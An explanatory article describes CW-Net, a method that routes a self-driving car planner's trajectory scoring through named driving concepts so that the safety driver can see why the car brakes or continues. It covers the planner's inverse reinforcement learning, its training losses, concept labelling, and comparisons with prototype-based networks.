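# CW-Net: building driving concepts into a self-driving car's decisions

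## How the self-driving planner chose a path before CW-Net

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) is a method for showing the person in a self-driving car why the car acts as it does. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the self-driving company Motional built it as an addition to an existing driving system. It makes that system evaluate possible paths using named driving situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and displays those names while the car drives.

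CW-Net addresses the problem of a self-driving car that brakes when nobody in it can tell why. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes a car that halts unexpectedly during a smooth ride on a clear road in good weather. The car may have detected a hazard that the person missed, in which case the person should leave it alone, or it may have malfunctioned, in which case the person should take over. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the example of a car that brakes for no apparent reason and blocks the path of an emergency vehicle. During road tests, the safety driver, a trained person who supervises the car and can take control at any moment, makes this judgement.

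Eoin Kenny, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, led the work, and Julie Shah of MIT and Momchil Tomov of Motional were the senior authors. The team posted a preprint in November 2024 and revised it in December 2025 and June 2026. Nature published the paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, on 2 September 2026. A figure from the 2024 preprint may therefore differ from the published version.

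### From perception to the wheels

In Motional's driving system, perception software uses data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to work out what is around the car. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a path that specifies where the car will be, which way it will point and how fast it will go at each moment of the next few seconds. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

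The planner receives something like a list of what is around the car, never a camera image. MIT News describes planners as processing camera and lidar data, which is true of the system as a whole but imprecise for this planner. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) lists the inputs to DriveIRL, the Motional planner from which the CW-Net work's planner descends. Each car, cyclist or pedestrian appears as a type, a box with a position and orientation, and a speed. DriveIRL also receives the car's own speed, acceleration and steering; a detailed map (lane centres, road edges, crosswalks, traffic lights, speed limits); the route; and about a second of history. Motional's engineers call all this the scene context.

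The perception system can detect a cyclist and label it correctly without affecting which path the planner chooses, because the planner sets how much weight each detected object gets.

On the test car, another piece of software, Lab2Car, sat between the planner and the controller. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) present it as a way to run experimental planners on real roads without trusting them fully. Lab2Car treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch. It fits a smooth curve to the sketch, then limits how far the car may move to either side without leaving the drivable surface and how far forward it may go at each moment without hitting something. Within those limits, an optimiser computes a comfortable trajectory that the car can physically follow and that stays near the sketch where possible.

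Lab2Car's corrections can be large. Heim and colleagues tested it with Urban Driver, a different learned planner that imitates human drivers, on about 1,600 simulated scenes from Las Vegas. When Lab2Car tracked the planner's trajectory and ignored obstacles, the car had 0.057 front collisions per scene. With the full set of limits, the rate fell to 0.008, but the car also travelled less far, 136 metres per scene instead of 215. On a private track, with the limits for moving obstacles switched off, the safety driver had to intervene twice because the planner did not stop for the vehicle ahead. With those limits on, the car stopped safely.

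Someone in the driver's seat would have seen the car stop properly behind other vehicles and could not have known that the planner had chosen to drive on. An unexplained stop can therefore happen because perception detected an object that is not there, because the planner chose to stop, or because the safeguards below the planner stopped the car. CW-Net's explanations cover the planner's part.

### Choosing among 146 trajectories

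The original planner, Motional's experimental neural-network planner before the team added CW-Net, generates a fixed set of candidate paths, scores each one and picks the best. It does this with four components, which the preprint labels with letters.

The scene encoder, H, compresses the scene context into an embedding, a list of numbers in which a neural network encodes its input. The trajectory generator, G, proposes candidate trajectories. In the November 2024 version of the preprint, there are 146 candidates, 143 from a hand-written generator and 3 from a learned predictor. The joint encoder, E, then combines the scene embedding with each candidate in turn, producing a new embedding for each pair. This step is necessary because whether a trajectory is good depends on the scene. For example, holding a steady ten metres per second is sensible on an empty street but disastrous behind a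 stopped lorry. Finally, the reward layer, R, turns each joint embedding into a single number, the candidate's score.

If $x$ stands for the scene context and $\tau$ for a trajectory, the choice is

$$\hat{\tau} = \underset{\tau \in G(x)}{\arg\max}\; R\big(E(H(x), \tau)\big)$$

The planner chooses the highest-scoring trajectory from those G proposes for the scene. The car starts to follow it, and moments later the planner repeats the procedure with a new scene.

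The candidate trajectories differ mostly in speed. In the 2022 version of DriveIRL, the generator laid trajectories along the planned route with a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to moderate acceleration at 1.5, and typically produced between 50 and 150 candidates. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of smooth trajectories that reach a hand-picked set of distances ahead. With either generator, the planner mainly chooses how hard to brake or accelerate along a lane that the route has already fixed. If the car stops unexpectedly, a braking candidate has outscored the candidates that kept going.

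This division of labour is practical because hand-written code can guarantee that every candidate is drivable and follows the route, so the learned part only has to rank them. But Tomov and colleagues report that most of DriveIRL's fixed candidates are poorly suited to most scenes, because they brake or accelerate too much, and that sometimes none of them is appropriate. The planner still picks the highest-scoring candidate in that case, and the score alone doesn't show that all the candidates were poor.

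### Learning the score from human driving

Engineers traditionally wrote the scoring function by hand, with points for progress and penalties for harsh braking or a small gap. Phan-Minh and colleagues call this painstaking, since a change that improves one kind of behaviour often makes another worse. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, does not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to specify the reward.

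Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an unstated reward guided some behaviour, and searches for a reward that would explain it. Here, the reward is the planner's score. According to the 2024 preprint, the original planner learned this score from 80 hours of expert driving.

The procedure, as Phan-Minh and colleagues describe it for DriveIRL, goes through the recordings moment by moment. For each moment the recording contains both the scene and what the human driver did over the following seconds. The generator proposes its candidates for that scene. The training program discards the ones that look unsafe, finds the remaining candidate closest to the human's actual path, and treats that candidate, $\tau^*$, as the right answer. The network scores all the candidates, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

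$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp r(\tau)}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the score of a trajectory, and the sum runs over every candidate. With three candidates scored 2, 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of about 0.67. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase $P(\tau^*)$, which raises the score of the human-like candidate and lowers the scores of the others. This version is called "maximum entropy" inverse reinforcement learning.

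One refinement deals with the dullness of most driving. In DriveIRL's own dataset the car drove straight in nearly 90 per cent of the scenes and stood still throughout in 29 per cent, while it approached a stopped vehicle in only about 8 per cent. A network could do well on average by mastering the easy scenes alone. DriveIRL therefore uses a focal loss, where "loss" means the quantity that training tries to make small:

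$$\ell = -\big(1 - P(\tau^*)\big)^{2} \log P(\tau^*)$$

The squared factor makes scenes that the network already handles count less. Without it, a scene where the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 counts about 22 times as much as one where it gives 0.9. The factor raises that ratio to about 1,770.

The planner's performance also depended on which path it was trained to treat as the right answer. When Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it on the human's exact path instead of the nearest candidate, its comfort score in simulation dropped from 0.84 to 0.55. They attributed the drop to a mismatch between training and driving, because the exact path is not among the candidates when the car drives. When they let the program pick the right answer from a pool that included unsafe candidates, the collision rate rose from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

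None of this teaches the network why the human driver acted. The recordings show that a driver slowed down, but not whether it was for the pedestrian or for the parked van beside her. Training rewards any scoring that ranks the human-like trajectory first, so the network can learn to rely on the wrong feature of the scene if that feature and the right one usually occur together in the data. When the wrong feature appears on the road without the right one, the car may brake for something a human driver would not have reacted to.

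### A black box with known gaps

Engineers could partly interpret how the 2022 version of DriveIRL scored trajectories. Its scoring network used six hand-designed measurements of each trajectory: the time to a possible collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the sharpest change in acceleration, the strongest sideways force, the fit with the car's recent motion, and the speed limit. This small network, with about 88,700 adjustable weights, gave each measurement a partial score and computed the trajectory's total as a weighted sum of these. An engineer could at least see which measurements had lowered the total, even if the partial scores mixed with one another before the final sum.

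The original planner in the CW-Net work uses learned embeddings instead of those measurements. Training determines the numbers in an embedding, so nobody chose what each one should represent, and any one of them may reflect many features of the scene at once. People call such a planner a black box for this reason, even though Motional's engineers can print every weight and every number that passes from E to R. They can see that a braking trajectory scored highest, but the score doesn't explain why the car braked. CW-Net adds a layer of named concepts between the joint encoder and the reward layer.

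The opacity is more worrying because, according to Heim and colleagues, learned planners tend to fail in unusual situations, and their implicit rules make it hard to predict when. In one test of DriveIRL on the crowded Las Vegas Strip, without a safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. Some of the interruptions were mandatory, for example at construction zones, but the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With a filter that removed candidates likely to end in a collision, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all the takeovers were mandatory. These tests were too short to reveal much about rare failures.

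TreeIRL, Motional's 2025 successor to this planner, keeps the learned scoring but searches for promising trajectories in each scene instead of choosing from a fixed set. Tomov and colleagues trained its scorer on 1,360 hours of human driving, 17 times the amount in the 2024 preprint. Tomov describes the planner used in the CW-Net tests as "an earlier experimental version" with competitive performance but "notable gaps".

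The team chose this planner partly because its gaps would surprise people. That suits the purpose, because if a car always does what its driver expects, an explanation has no wrong expectation to correct. But the choice also limits how far the results generalize, since a more polished planner would behave oddly less often and give explanations fewer chances to help. The failures that CW-Net exposed in this planner also don't describe the software in Motional's current cars.

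## How CW-Net makes concepts part of the choice

CW-Net changes only the last step of the original planner. It keeps the scene encoder H, the trajectory generator G and the joint encoder E, whose weights stayed fixed while the new layers were trained. It replaces the reward layer R with two new layers. The concept layer, C, turns each joint embedding into one number for each named concept, and the new reward layer, R′, turns those numbers into the trajectory's score.

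Where the original planner scored a trajectory $\tau$ as $R(E(h, \tau))$, with $h = H(x)$ for the scene embedding, CW-Net computes

$$r' = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau))\big)$$

The planner still follows the highest-scoring candidate.

R′ receives only the concept scores, not the embedding, the map or the list of nearby objects, so a fact about the scene can affect the choice only by changing at least one concept score. Under the formula, the concept scores together determine the ranking of the candidates. Tomov makes a stronger claim, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but a single concept often can't determine the ranking alone. The formula also doesn't establish whether a score always means what its name suggests.

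CW-Net leaves H, G and E unchanged, so MIT News is right about those parts when it reports that CW-Net produces its explanations without altering the original deep learning model. But a car running CW-Net gets its scores from R′, so it can choose differently from a car running the original planner in the same scene. To keep such differences small, the team trained the new layers to copy the original planner's decisions as well as to recognise the concepts.

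Freezing the encoders also ties the explanation to this particular planner, because C can use only what E's embedding contains. If E's original training led it to discard information about cyclists, C has little to base a score on, even when the perception system has detected a cyclist. A low score for "close to cyclist" when one is plainly visible may therefore mean that the planner isn't taking the cyclist into account, or it may be a mistake by C. The driver can't tell which from the display alone.

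### What the reward layer receives and what the driver sees

R′ receives raw concept scores for every candidate trajectory, while the driver sees percentages for only the trajectory that the planner chose. For example, with the 2024 preprint's 146 candidates and a hypothetical ten concepts, R′ would receive 1,460 raw scores at each planning step, and the driver would see at most ten percentages.

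R′ gives identical rewards to candidates with identical concept scores. If C produced only yes-or-no answers, R′ could not rank a trajectory that brakes at 2 metres per second squared against one that brakes at 3 if both deserved the same answers on every concept. Raw scores can take any value, so R′ can use small differences between them to separate similar candidates. They also allow leakage, in which a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

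Converting raw scores to percentages hides some of these differences. The usual conversion, the logistic curve, turns raw scores of 5 and 8 into 99.3 and 99.97 per cent. A driver would treat those percentages as the same, but a reward layer that uses the raw scores could respond very differently to 5 and 8.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the planner has only two candidates, "stop" and "continue", and only two concepts. STOPPED stands for the car being at rest and scores 0.9 for the stopping trajectory and 0.1 for the continuing one. ASV stands for "approaching stopped vehicle" and has the same score for both candidates, because the road ahead is the same whichever the planner picks. Suppose also that the reward layer has learned this rule:

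$$r' = \text{STOPPED} \times (2 \times \text{ASV} - 1)$$

The bracket is negative when ASV is below 0.5 and positive when ASV is above 0.5. Being at rest therefore lowers the reward on a clear road and raises it behind a stopped vehicle.

| ASV | Candidate | STOPPED | Reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | stop | 0.9 | 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72 | |
| 0.1 | continue | 0.1 | 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.08 | chosen |
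| 0.8 | stop | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | chosen |
| 0.8 | continue | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | |

When ASV is 0.1, continuing scores −0.08 and stopping scores −0.72, so the car continues. When ASV rises to 0.8, stopping scores 0.54 and continuing scores 0.06, so the car stops. The display would then show STOPPED at 90 per cent and "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80 per cent, and a driver would reasonably conclude that the car stopped for a vehicle ahead.

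ASV changes the outcome here only because the rule multiplies it by STOPPED. If the rule added the concepts instead, as in $r' = a \times \text{STOPPED} + b \times \text{ASV}$, the ASV term would add the same amount to both candidates, leaving a difference of $0.8a$ between stopping and continuing. The toy car would then always stop if $a$ is positive and never stop if $a$ is negative, whatever is on the road. A concept with the same score for every candidate can change the choice only by interacting with a concept whose score differs between them.

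C can also give a concept different scores for different candidates, because its input is an embedding of the scene and the trajectory together. A purely additive rule can then use the concept, but the display becomes harder to interpret. Suppose "close to cyclist" scores 0.9 for continuing and 0.2 for stopping, and the reward layer subtracts that score. Stopping gets −0.2 and continuing gets −0.9, so the car stops. The driver sees only the chosen trajectory's score for "close to cyclist", 20 per cent, although the car stopped because of the 90 per cent on the trajectory it rejected. How often this could mislead someone depends on how much the real concept scores vary between candidates.

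The driver doesn't learn the rule itself from either example. The display shows the inputs to R′ for one trajectory, but not how much weight R′ puts on each concept or which way the concept pushed the choice. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" as the car brakes infers the connection from common sense. This is usually easy, but the design doesn't force R′ to use the concept as a person would.

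### The parallel version

In the parallel version, the original reward layer R stays in place and C sits on a side branch. R still picks the trajectory, $\hat{\tau}$, as it did before CW-Net. C reads the same embeddings, and the display shows the concept scores for R's pick:

$$\text{display} = C\big(E(h, \hat{\tau})\big)$$

Nothing that C computes reaches R, so the car drives exactly as the original planner would. This suits an engineer who wants to study an existing planner without putting a copy on the road. But the design doesn't guarantee that R used the concepts on the display. R might have stopped the car because of an unnamed pattern in the embedding, while C reported "approaching stopped vehicle" because a stopped vehicle was also there.

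In the toy example, if an engineer manually changes the ASV score from 0.8 to 0.1 in the full version, the car continues instead of stopping. In the parallel version, the same edit only changes a percentage on the screen.

The parallel version still uses the planner's own embedding, so it is more informative than a separate program that makes predictions from the road scene. If C detects no cyclist in the embedding, R may well have had little information about one either, though R may use something that C misses.

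Researchers had already built tools that examine a trained network in this way. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept-based networks, describes concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's embedding that correspond to ideas a person would recognise. Researchers can analyse a network by measuring how sensitive a prediction is to such a direction, but this doesn't change the network's architecture or training. The full version of CW-Net builds on a different design, in which the network has to use the concepts.

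### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of concepts that people can understand, then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. For example, a bird classifier might estimate whether a photograph shows a yellow belly or a pointed beak, then name the species from such attributes. According to MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), human experts usually define the concepts in advance. In CW-Net, C estimates the concepts and R′ computes the prediction from them.

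According to Knab and colleagues, one practical benefit of the design is that people can correct it. In their example, a model wrongly gives "bed" a score of 0.8 for a photograph of a living room. When a user sets that score to 0, the model changes its answer to "living room" without retraining. Another benefit is that engineers can locate a fault. If the model calls a living room a bedroom, they can check the concept scores to see whether it detected a bed that was not there or drew the wrong conclusion from correct concepts. The same check applies to driving. A high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road suggests a fault in the concept scores or the embedding they come from, while a correct high score followed by a decision to drive on suggests a fault in R′.

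The design works without loss only if the concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the output. Knab and colleagues write this condition as $y \perp x \mid c$, which means that once the concept scores $c$ are known, the original input $x$ adds nothing to the prediction of the output $y$. When the list of concepts is incomplete, either the model loses useful information and performs worse, or the scores of unrelated concepts end up carrying that information. Adding concepts or making the final stage more complex can recover the performance, but it makes the model harder for people to understand.

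This condition is demanding for a planner. If nobody has included a concept for a child's ball rolling into the road, R′ receives no score for it, and the car can react to the ball only if the ball changes another concept's score. The original planner had no such restriction, because R could use any pattern in the embedding.

Knab and colleagues note that the final stage of a concept bottleneck model is often linear, a weighted sum of the concept scores, so that a user can see how much each concept contributed. The worked example shows that a weighted sum fits a planner poorly, because a concept that describes the road ahead and has the same score for every candidate trajectory adds the same amount to each total and can't affect the choice. For such a concept to matter, either R′ has to combine concepts in a more complicated way, or C has to score the same concept differently for different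 trajectories. Both make it harder to follow how concepts lead to a decision.

Others had put a concept bottleneck into a driving system before CW-Net. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (2024) used a layer of human-defined concepts to predict a vehicle's control commands and explain sequences of driving scenes. CW-Net instead computes a separate set of concept scores for each path the car might take and uses them to compare the paths.

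CW-Net is even closer to the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which converts an already trained network. The engineer keeps most of the network, inserts a concept layer near the end, and trains a new final stage on the concept scores. This preserves what the network has learned and avoids training everything from scratch. CW-Net applies the same procedure to a planner. Its frozen encoders keep what the original planner learned from human driving, and only C and R′ need training.

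"Post-hoc" has two meanings here. In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, it refers to when the engineer adds the bottleneck, which every decision then passes through. Researchers also use the word for explanations that a separate tool produces after a model has made its decision, and Tomov stresses that CW-Net's explanations are not guesses of that sort. The parallel version of CW-Net is post-hoc in both senses, while the full version is post-hoc only in the first sense.

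CW-Net can also be used with networks that control a car directly instead of scoring trajectories. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Julie Shah co-wrote, describes a simple racing game used to test CW-Net. The frozen network takes the game's pixels as input and controls steering, throttle and brake. The concepts are "left", "right" and "straight".

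### From past examples to named situations

Eoin Kenny and Julie Shah had already built a system that forced a trained network to decide through examples people could understand, rather than through named concepts as CW-Net does. Their approach comes from case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by finding similar old ones and reusing what worked. A doctor who says that a rash looks like last month's measles case is reasoning this way, and the old case also serves as the explanation.

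*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) built case-based reasoning into a neural network with a layer of prototypes, each a list of numbers that resembles an encoded training example. The network classifies a new input by how close its encoding is to each prototype, and a decoder turns the prototypes into images that people can view. Later networks compared parts of images rather than whole images.

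*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) adapted the idea to agents that act. Its prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, keeps a trained agent's encoder and replaces the last layer with a comparison against stored examples. The code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, lists "left turn", "right turn", "accelerate" and "brake" as the prototypes for driving. If the current moment resembles the examples of turning left and accelerating, the car turns left and accelerates.

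Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation. The encoder turns the current state into an embedding $z$. For each action $i$ and prototype $j$, a small projection network turns $z$ into $z_{i,j}$, a version suited to that one comparison. PW-Net then measures how similar this is to the stored prototype $p_{i,j}$:

$$\text{sim}_{i,j} = \log\left(\frac{(z_{i,j} - p_{i,j})^2 + 1}{(z_{i,j} - p_{i,j})^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

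Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, a perfect match gives a similarity of about 9.2, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a squared distance of 100 gives 0.01, so only close matches count for much. The agent's output for each action is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\, \text{sim}_{i,j}$$

People choose the prototypes and the weights $W'$ by hand. For steering, they could give "right turn" a weight of +1 and "left turn" −1. Training adjusts only the projection networks, until the wrapped agent reproduces the original agent's actions.

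PW-Net performed about as well as the agents it wrapped. In the racing game, Borzillo and colleagues measured an average reward of 218.6 for PW-Net and 218.4 for the original agent. In the video game Pong, the figures were 10.7 and 11.9. In a user study by Kenny and colleagues, people performed better with PW-Net than with standard interpretability methods or an unexplained agent, and their trust better matched what the agent could do. The CW-Net team therefore had reason to expect that wrapping a trained network could preserve its behaviour, though driving in Las Vegas traffic is very different from playing a racing game.

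In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) object that hand-picked prototypes are expensive, hard to scale and inconsistent across tasks. Letting the network learn its own prototypes may not solve these problems. When Borzillo and colleagues tested a variant of PW-Net that did so, its reward in the racing game fell to 112. The variant also learned its final weights and used one projection network instead of many, so the drop can't be attributed to the prototypes alone. Their own redesign, which also learned its prototypes but started them from clusters of recorded states, reached 219.4. Vamshi and Yang instead select a real recorded moment for each type of action automatically, before training the wrapper, and report results similar to PW-Net's in standard test environments.

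CW-Net replaces the stored examples with general concepts. Its concept layer learns from many labelled scenes what cases of "approaching stopped vehicle" have in common. This makes the explanation much quicker to understand. A person shown a past scene has to work out which similarity mattered, such as the lorry, the junction or the rain. A person shown the words "approaching stopped vehicle" knows immediately, which is a big help to a safety driver who has a second or two to decide whether to take over.

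CW-Net's types also explain more than PW-Net's driving prototypes, which are named after actions. It doesn't help a driver much to hear that the car is braking because the moment resembles other moments of braking. Many of CW-Net's concepts describe what is around the car, so they give a reason for braking that the driver can check by looking through the windscreen.

But a driver can no longer inspect the evidence behind the explanation. A prototype is a recorded moment, so a viewer can examine it and might notice that the "similar" scene is nothing like the present one. A percentage next to a concept's name gives a viewer no scene to compare. Vamshi and Yang make this objection to concept methods in general, arguing that people without expertise find it harder to understand an agent when they can't reason by analogy with a concrete case. They also point out that concept methods usually need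 a vocabulary fixed in advance or data labelled with the concepts. CW-Net needs labels for a very large number of scenes, whereas PW-Net needed a handful of well-chosen examples.

A single number per concept also leaves out detail that an example would keep. "Close to cyclist: 80 per cent" is the same whether the cyclist is overtaking on the left or wobbling out from the kerb ahead. Rountree and colleagues criticise CW-Net for this, saying that a single number can indicate whether a concept is present, or how strongly, but not the form it takes. Their successor gives each concept a vector, a short list of numbers whose length indicates whether the concept is present and whose direction encodes its form. This gives the reward layer more information, but a driver would still need some way to interpret the direction.

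The last step is also harder to inspect in CW-Net than in PW-Net. In PW-Net, a person sets the weights between prototypes and actions, so anyone can look up how a resemblance to "left turn" affects the steering. In CW-Net, R′ learns from data how to combine the concepts, so nobody specifies in advance what "approaching stopped vehicle" should make the car do. An engineer can still probe R′ by changing one score and seeing how the ranking changes, as in the toy example.

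## The driving concepts and the labelled data

A concept in CW-Net is a type of driving situation with a name and a set of labelled examples. The concept layer learns only from the examples, and the name is for the person reading the display. A score of 80 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle" therefore means the planner's embedding closely resembles the embeddings of training scenes with that label. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* points out in its 2024 version that the scores also help engineers by indicating which part of the training data is influencing the car at each moment.

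The 2024 preprint uses two vocabularies. One has eight labels, including "close", which applies when the car is within 3 metres of another vehicle. The other has ten, including labels for a cyclist, a pedestrian, and a pick-up and drop-off zone.

"Close" covers more situations than its name suggests. A typical American traffic lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.9, so two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are roughly 1.8 metres apart. If the 3 metres are measured between the vehicles' sides, the label applies whenever the car passes another in the next lane. It applies equally to a parked van alongside and a bumper straight ahead. A reading of 72 per cent shows how strongly the concept layer predicts the label, not how near the other vehicle is, and a car 2.9 metres away has the same label as one 30 centimetres away.

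Some labels describe the surroundings and others the car's own motion, while "approaching stopped vehicle" describes both. Labels for the surroundings make better explanations because a driver can check them through the windscreen. But labels for motion are more useful for distinguishing the candidate trajectories, which differ mostly in speed.

Rountree and colleagues tested how much the choice of vocabulary matters in their successor to CW-Net. They measured the share of the concepts' total effect on the output that came from concepts the labels marked as present, which should ideally be 100 per cent. In a simulated aircraft task with four concepts from pilots' vocabulary ("lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive"), the share was 97.3 per cent. Removing one concept lowered it to between 79.9 and 94.6 per cent, while merging two left it at 95.6 per cent or more. In the racing game,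 which has three concepts, merging two gave shares from 56.9 to 95.7 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for the full list. Removing or merging concepts can therefore do little harm or a lot, depending on the task and the concept. City driving involves far more situations than either task, and most of them have no label in a list of eight or ten.

### The 130 million examples

MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on "130 million examples of scenes from self-driving cars", with several labelled concepts in each scene. The 2024 preprint describes two much smaller collections, of 500,000 and 3 million scenes, and pairs each scene with 141 "further" trajectories. If each pairing of a scene with a trajectory counts as one training item, the collections contain 70.5 million and 423 million items, or 71 million and 426 million if the 141 are in addition to one main trajectory.

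None of these figures equals 130 million. At 141 trajectories per scene, 130 million items would require about 922,000 scenes, which matches neither collection. Neither MIT News nor the 2024 preprint explains the difference. The team may have changed the dataset before the paper appeared in Nature.

Each scene is a snapshot of a single moment, so counting the 130 million items as scenes would overstate how much driving the data covers. The original planner learned from 80 hours of driving. If the 3 million scenes came from those recordings, the team took about ten snapshots a second. At that rate, 130 million scenes would require about 3,600 hours of driving, 45 times as much.

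Under either reading, the count overstates how varied the data is. If a cyclist stays in view for ten seconds, ten snapshots a second produce 100 scenes. Pairing each scene with 141 trajectories produces 14,100 training items, all about one cyclist on one street. MIT News says the size of the dataset enabled CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but the number of separate encounters with each concept would be better evidence for that.

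### Where the labels came from

The 2024 preprint doesn't state whether people or a program labelled the driving scenes, but a program probably did at least part of the work. The planner's input lists each nearby vehicle's type and position, so software can test the 3-metre rule for "close" without anyone watching a recording. It could find cyclists and pedestrians in the same list. The input also contains the speeds of both vehicles, which are needed to label "approaching stopped vehicle".

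The amount of labour also suggests that the labels weren't made by hand. At one second per label, a person would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work, to give 3 million scenes ten labels each, and about 180 years for 130 million scenes. Hand labelling is still possible, because people could have saved most of this effort by labelling whole stretches of a recording. For the racing game, which has much less data, the CW-Net release includes hand-made labels for more than 15,000 examples.

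Programs and people make different labelling mistakes. A program that labels the perception system's output repeats that system's errors, so if the system detects a nearby car that isn't there, the program labels the scene "close". But the program is consistent, whereas people may disagree about when a car is "approaching" something.

Mistakes in the labels may do more damage than a shortage of them. When Rountree and colleagues kept the concept labels for only 10 per cent of the data, the share of the effect that came from the concepts marked as present fell from 97.3 to 93.3 per cent in the aircraft task and rose from 75.3 to 77.9 per cent in the racing game. Both changes were within the variation between repeated runs. When they corrupted 10 per cent of the labels, the share fell to 71.6 per cent in the aircraft task and 61.8 per cent in the racing game. Accuracy at recognising the concepts,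 which is what researchers usually check, barely changed and so would not have revealed the problem. These results come from small simulated tasks using the successor's design, but they suggest that the undisclosed labelling method matters more to CW-Net than whether the dataset has 3 million scenes or 130 million.

### Labels for scenes, scores for trajectories

The labels appear to describe scenes rather than candidate trajectories. The 2024 preprint calls them "ground-truth scenario labels", and MIT News refers to labelled concepts "in each scene". If so, every trajectory paired with a scene has the same labels, and the concept layer C learns to detect a nearby cyclist whether the car would brake or speed up on the candidate trajectory.

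This suits labels for the surroundings but not labels for motion. If a recording shows the car at rest, a label such as "stopped" would also apply to a candidate that pulls away immediately. A standard set of bird photographs that Rountree and colleagues use has a similar mismatch. Its 112 attribute labels are assigned to species, not individual photographs, so a bird keeps the label "has yellow belly" even when a branch hides its belly.

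If C followed the scene labels perfectly, every candidate in a scene would have the same concept scores, and the reward layer R′ could not choose between them. CW-Net does choose, and it drives about as well as the original planner, so its concept scores must differ between candidates. If the labels are the same for every candidate, those differences come from the other part of the training, in which CW-Net learns to copy the original planner.

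### How training combines concepts and decisions

The team trained C and R′ together, using one loss for the concepts and one for the trajectory.

The concept loss has two forms. The first is for groups of concepts where at most one can be true at a time. CW-Net converts the raw scores in each group into percentages that add up to 100, using the same formula that turned DriveIRL's trajectory scores into probabilities. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the percentage for the correct concept, so it shrinks as that percentage rises. A driver reading these percentages needs to know that when one rises, the total of the others falls. If a group has no "none of these" label, its percentages still add up to 100 when none of its concepts fits.

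Concepts that can be true together each get a separate yes-or-no judgement. The logistic curve turns the raw score into a percentage $p$, and the loss depends on the label $y$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't:

$$\ell_{\text{concept}} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

A score of 80 per cent produces a loss of 0.22 when the concept is present and 1.61 when it is absent. The 2024 preprint's diagram of CW-Net shows sample scores of 35 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle", 72 per cent for "close" and 12 per cent for "close to cyclist". These add up to 119 per cent, so the three concepts can't all belong to one mutually exclusive group.

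As in DriveIRL's training, the trajectory loss falls as R′ gives the target trajectory a higher probability. DriveIRL's target was the trajectory closest to the human driver's, but CW-Net's is the one that the original planner chose. CW-Net therefore learns the original planner's mistakes along with its good decisions. This is deliberate, because a wrapper trained on human driving might drive better but would no longer explain the planner that the engineers wanted to understand. Using the original planner also saves work, since it can supply a target for any scene.

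The loss depends only on the probability R′ gives to the original planner's first choice, so R′ can still rank the other candidates quite differently from the original planner. It can also reach the same first choice through a different computation.

The total loss is the average of the two:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{concept}} + \ell_{\text{trajectory}}\big)$$

Averaging the two losses doesn't give the two tasks equal influence. A blind guess has a loss of about 4.96 when choosing among 142 trajectories, but only 0.69 on a yes-or-no concept. If the concept loss is an average over concepts, the trajectory loss makes up most of the total at the start of training. Rountree and colleagues instead multiply their concept loss by an adjustable weight, which lets an engineer choose how much driving accuracy to trade for better concept recognition.

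Training the two layers together also encourages leakage, where a concept's score carries extra information about the trajectory. If a cyclist is present, for example, C might give "close to cyclist" a raw score of 8 for a braking trajectory and 5 for one that continues. The concept loss is below 0.01 for each, but the difference helps R′ tell the two candidates apart, which lowers the trajectory loss and can lower the total.

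The team could have removed this incentive by training C on the labels first and freezing it before training R′. Training would then not have pushed C to encode anything beyond what the labels required. But because the labels are the same for every candidate, R′ could have used only accidental differences between candidates, and CW-Net would probably have copied the original planner less well.

### Rare labels

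Cyclists and stopped vehicles appear in a minority of scenes, so the team used a focal loss for the concepts, as DriveIRL did for its trajectories.

If 10 of 1,000 scenes contain a cyclist and C gives "close to cyclist" a probability of 1 per cent in every scene, the 10 scenes with a cyclist contribute about 46 to the ordinary loss and the other 990 about 10. With the squared factor that DriveIRL used, the 10 scenes still contribute about 45 but the 990 only about 0.001, so nearly all the correction C receives in training comes from the cyclists it missed.

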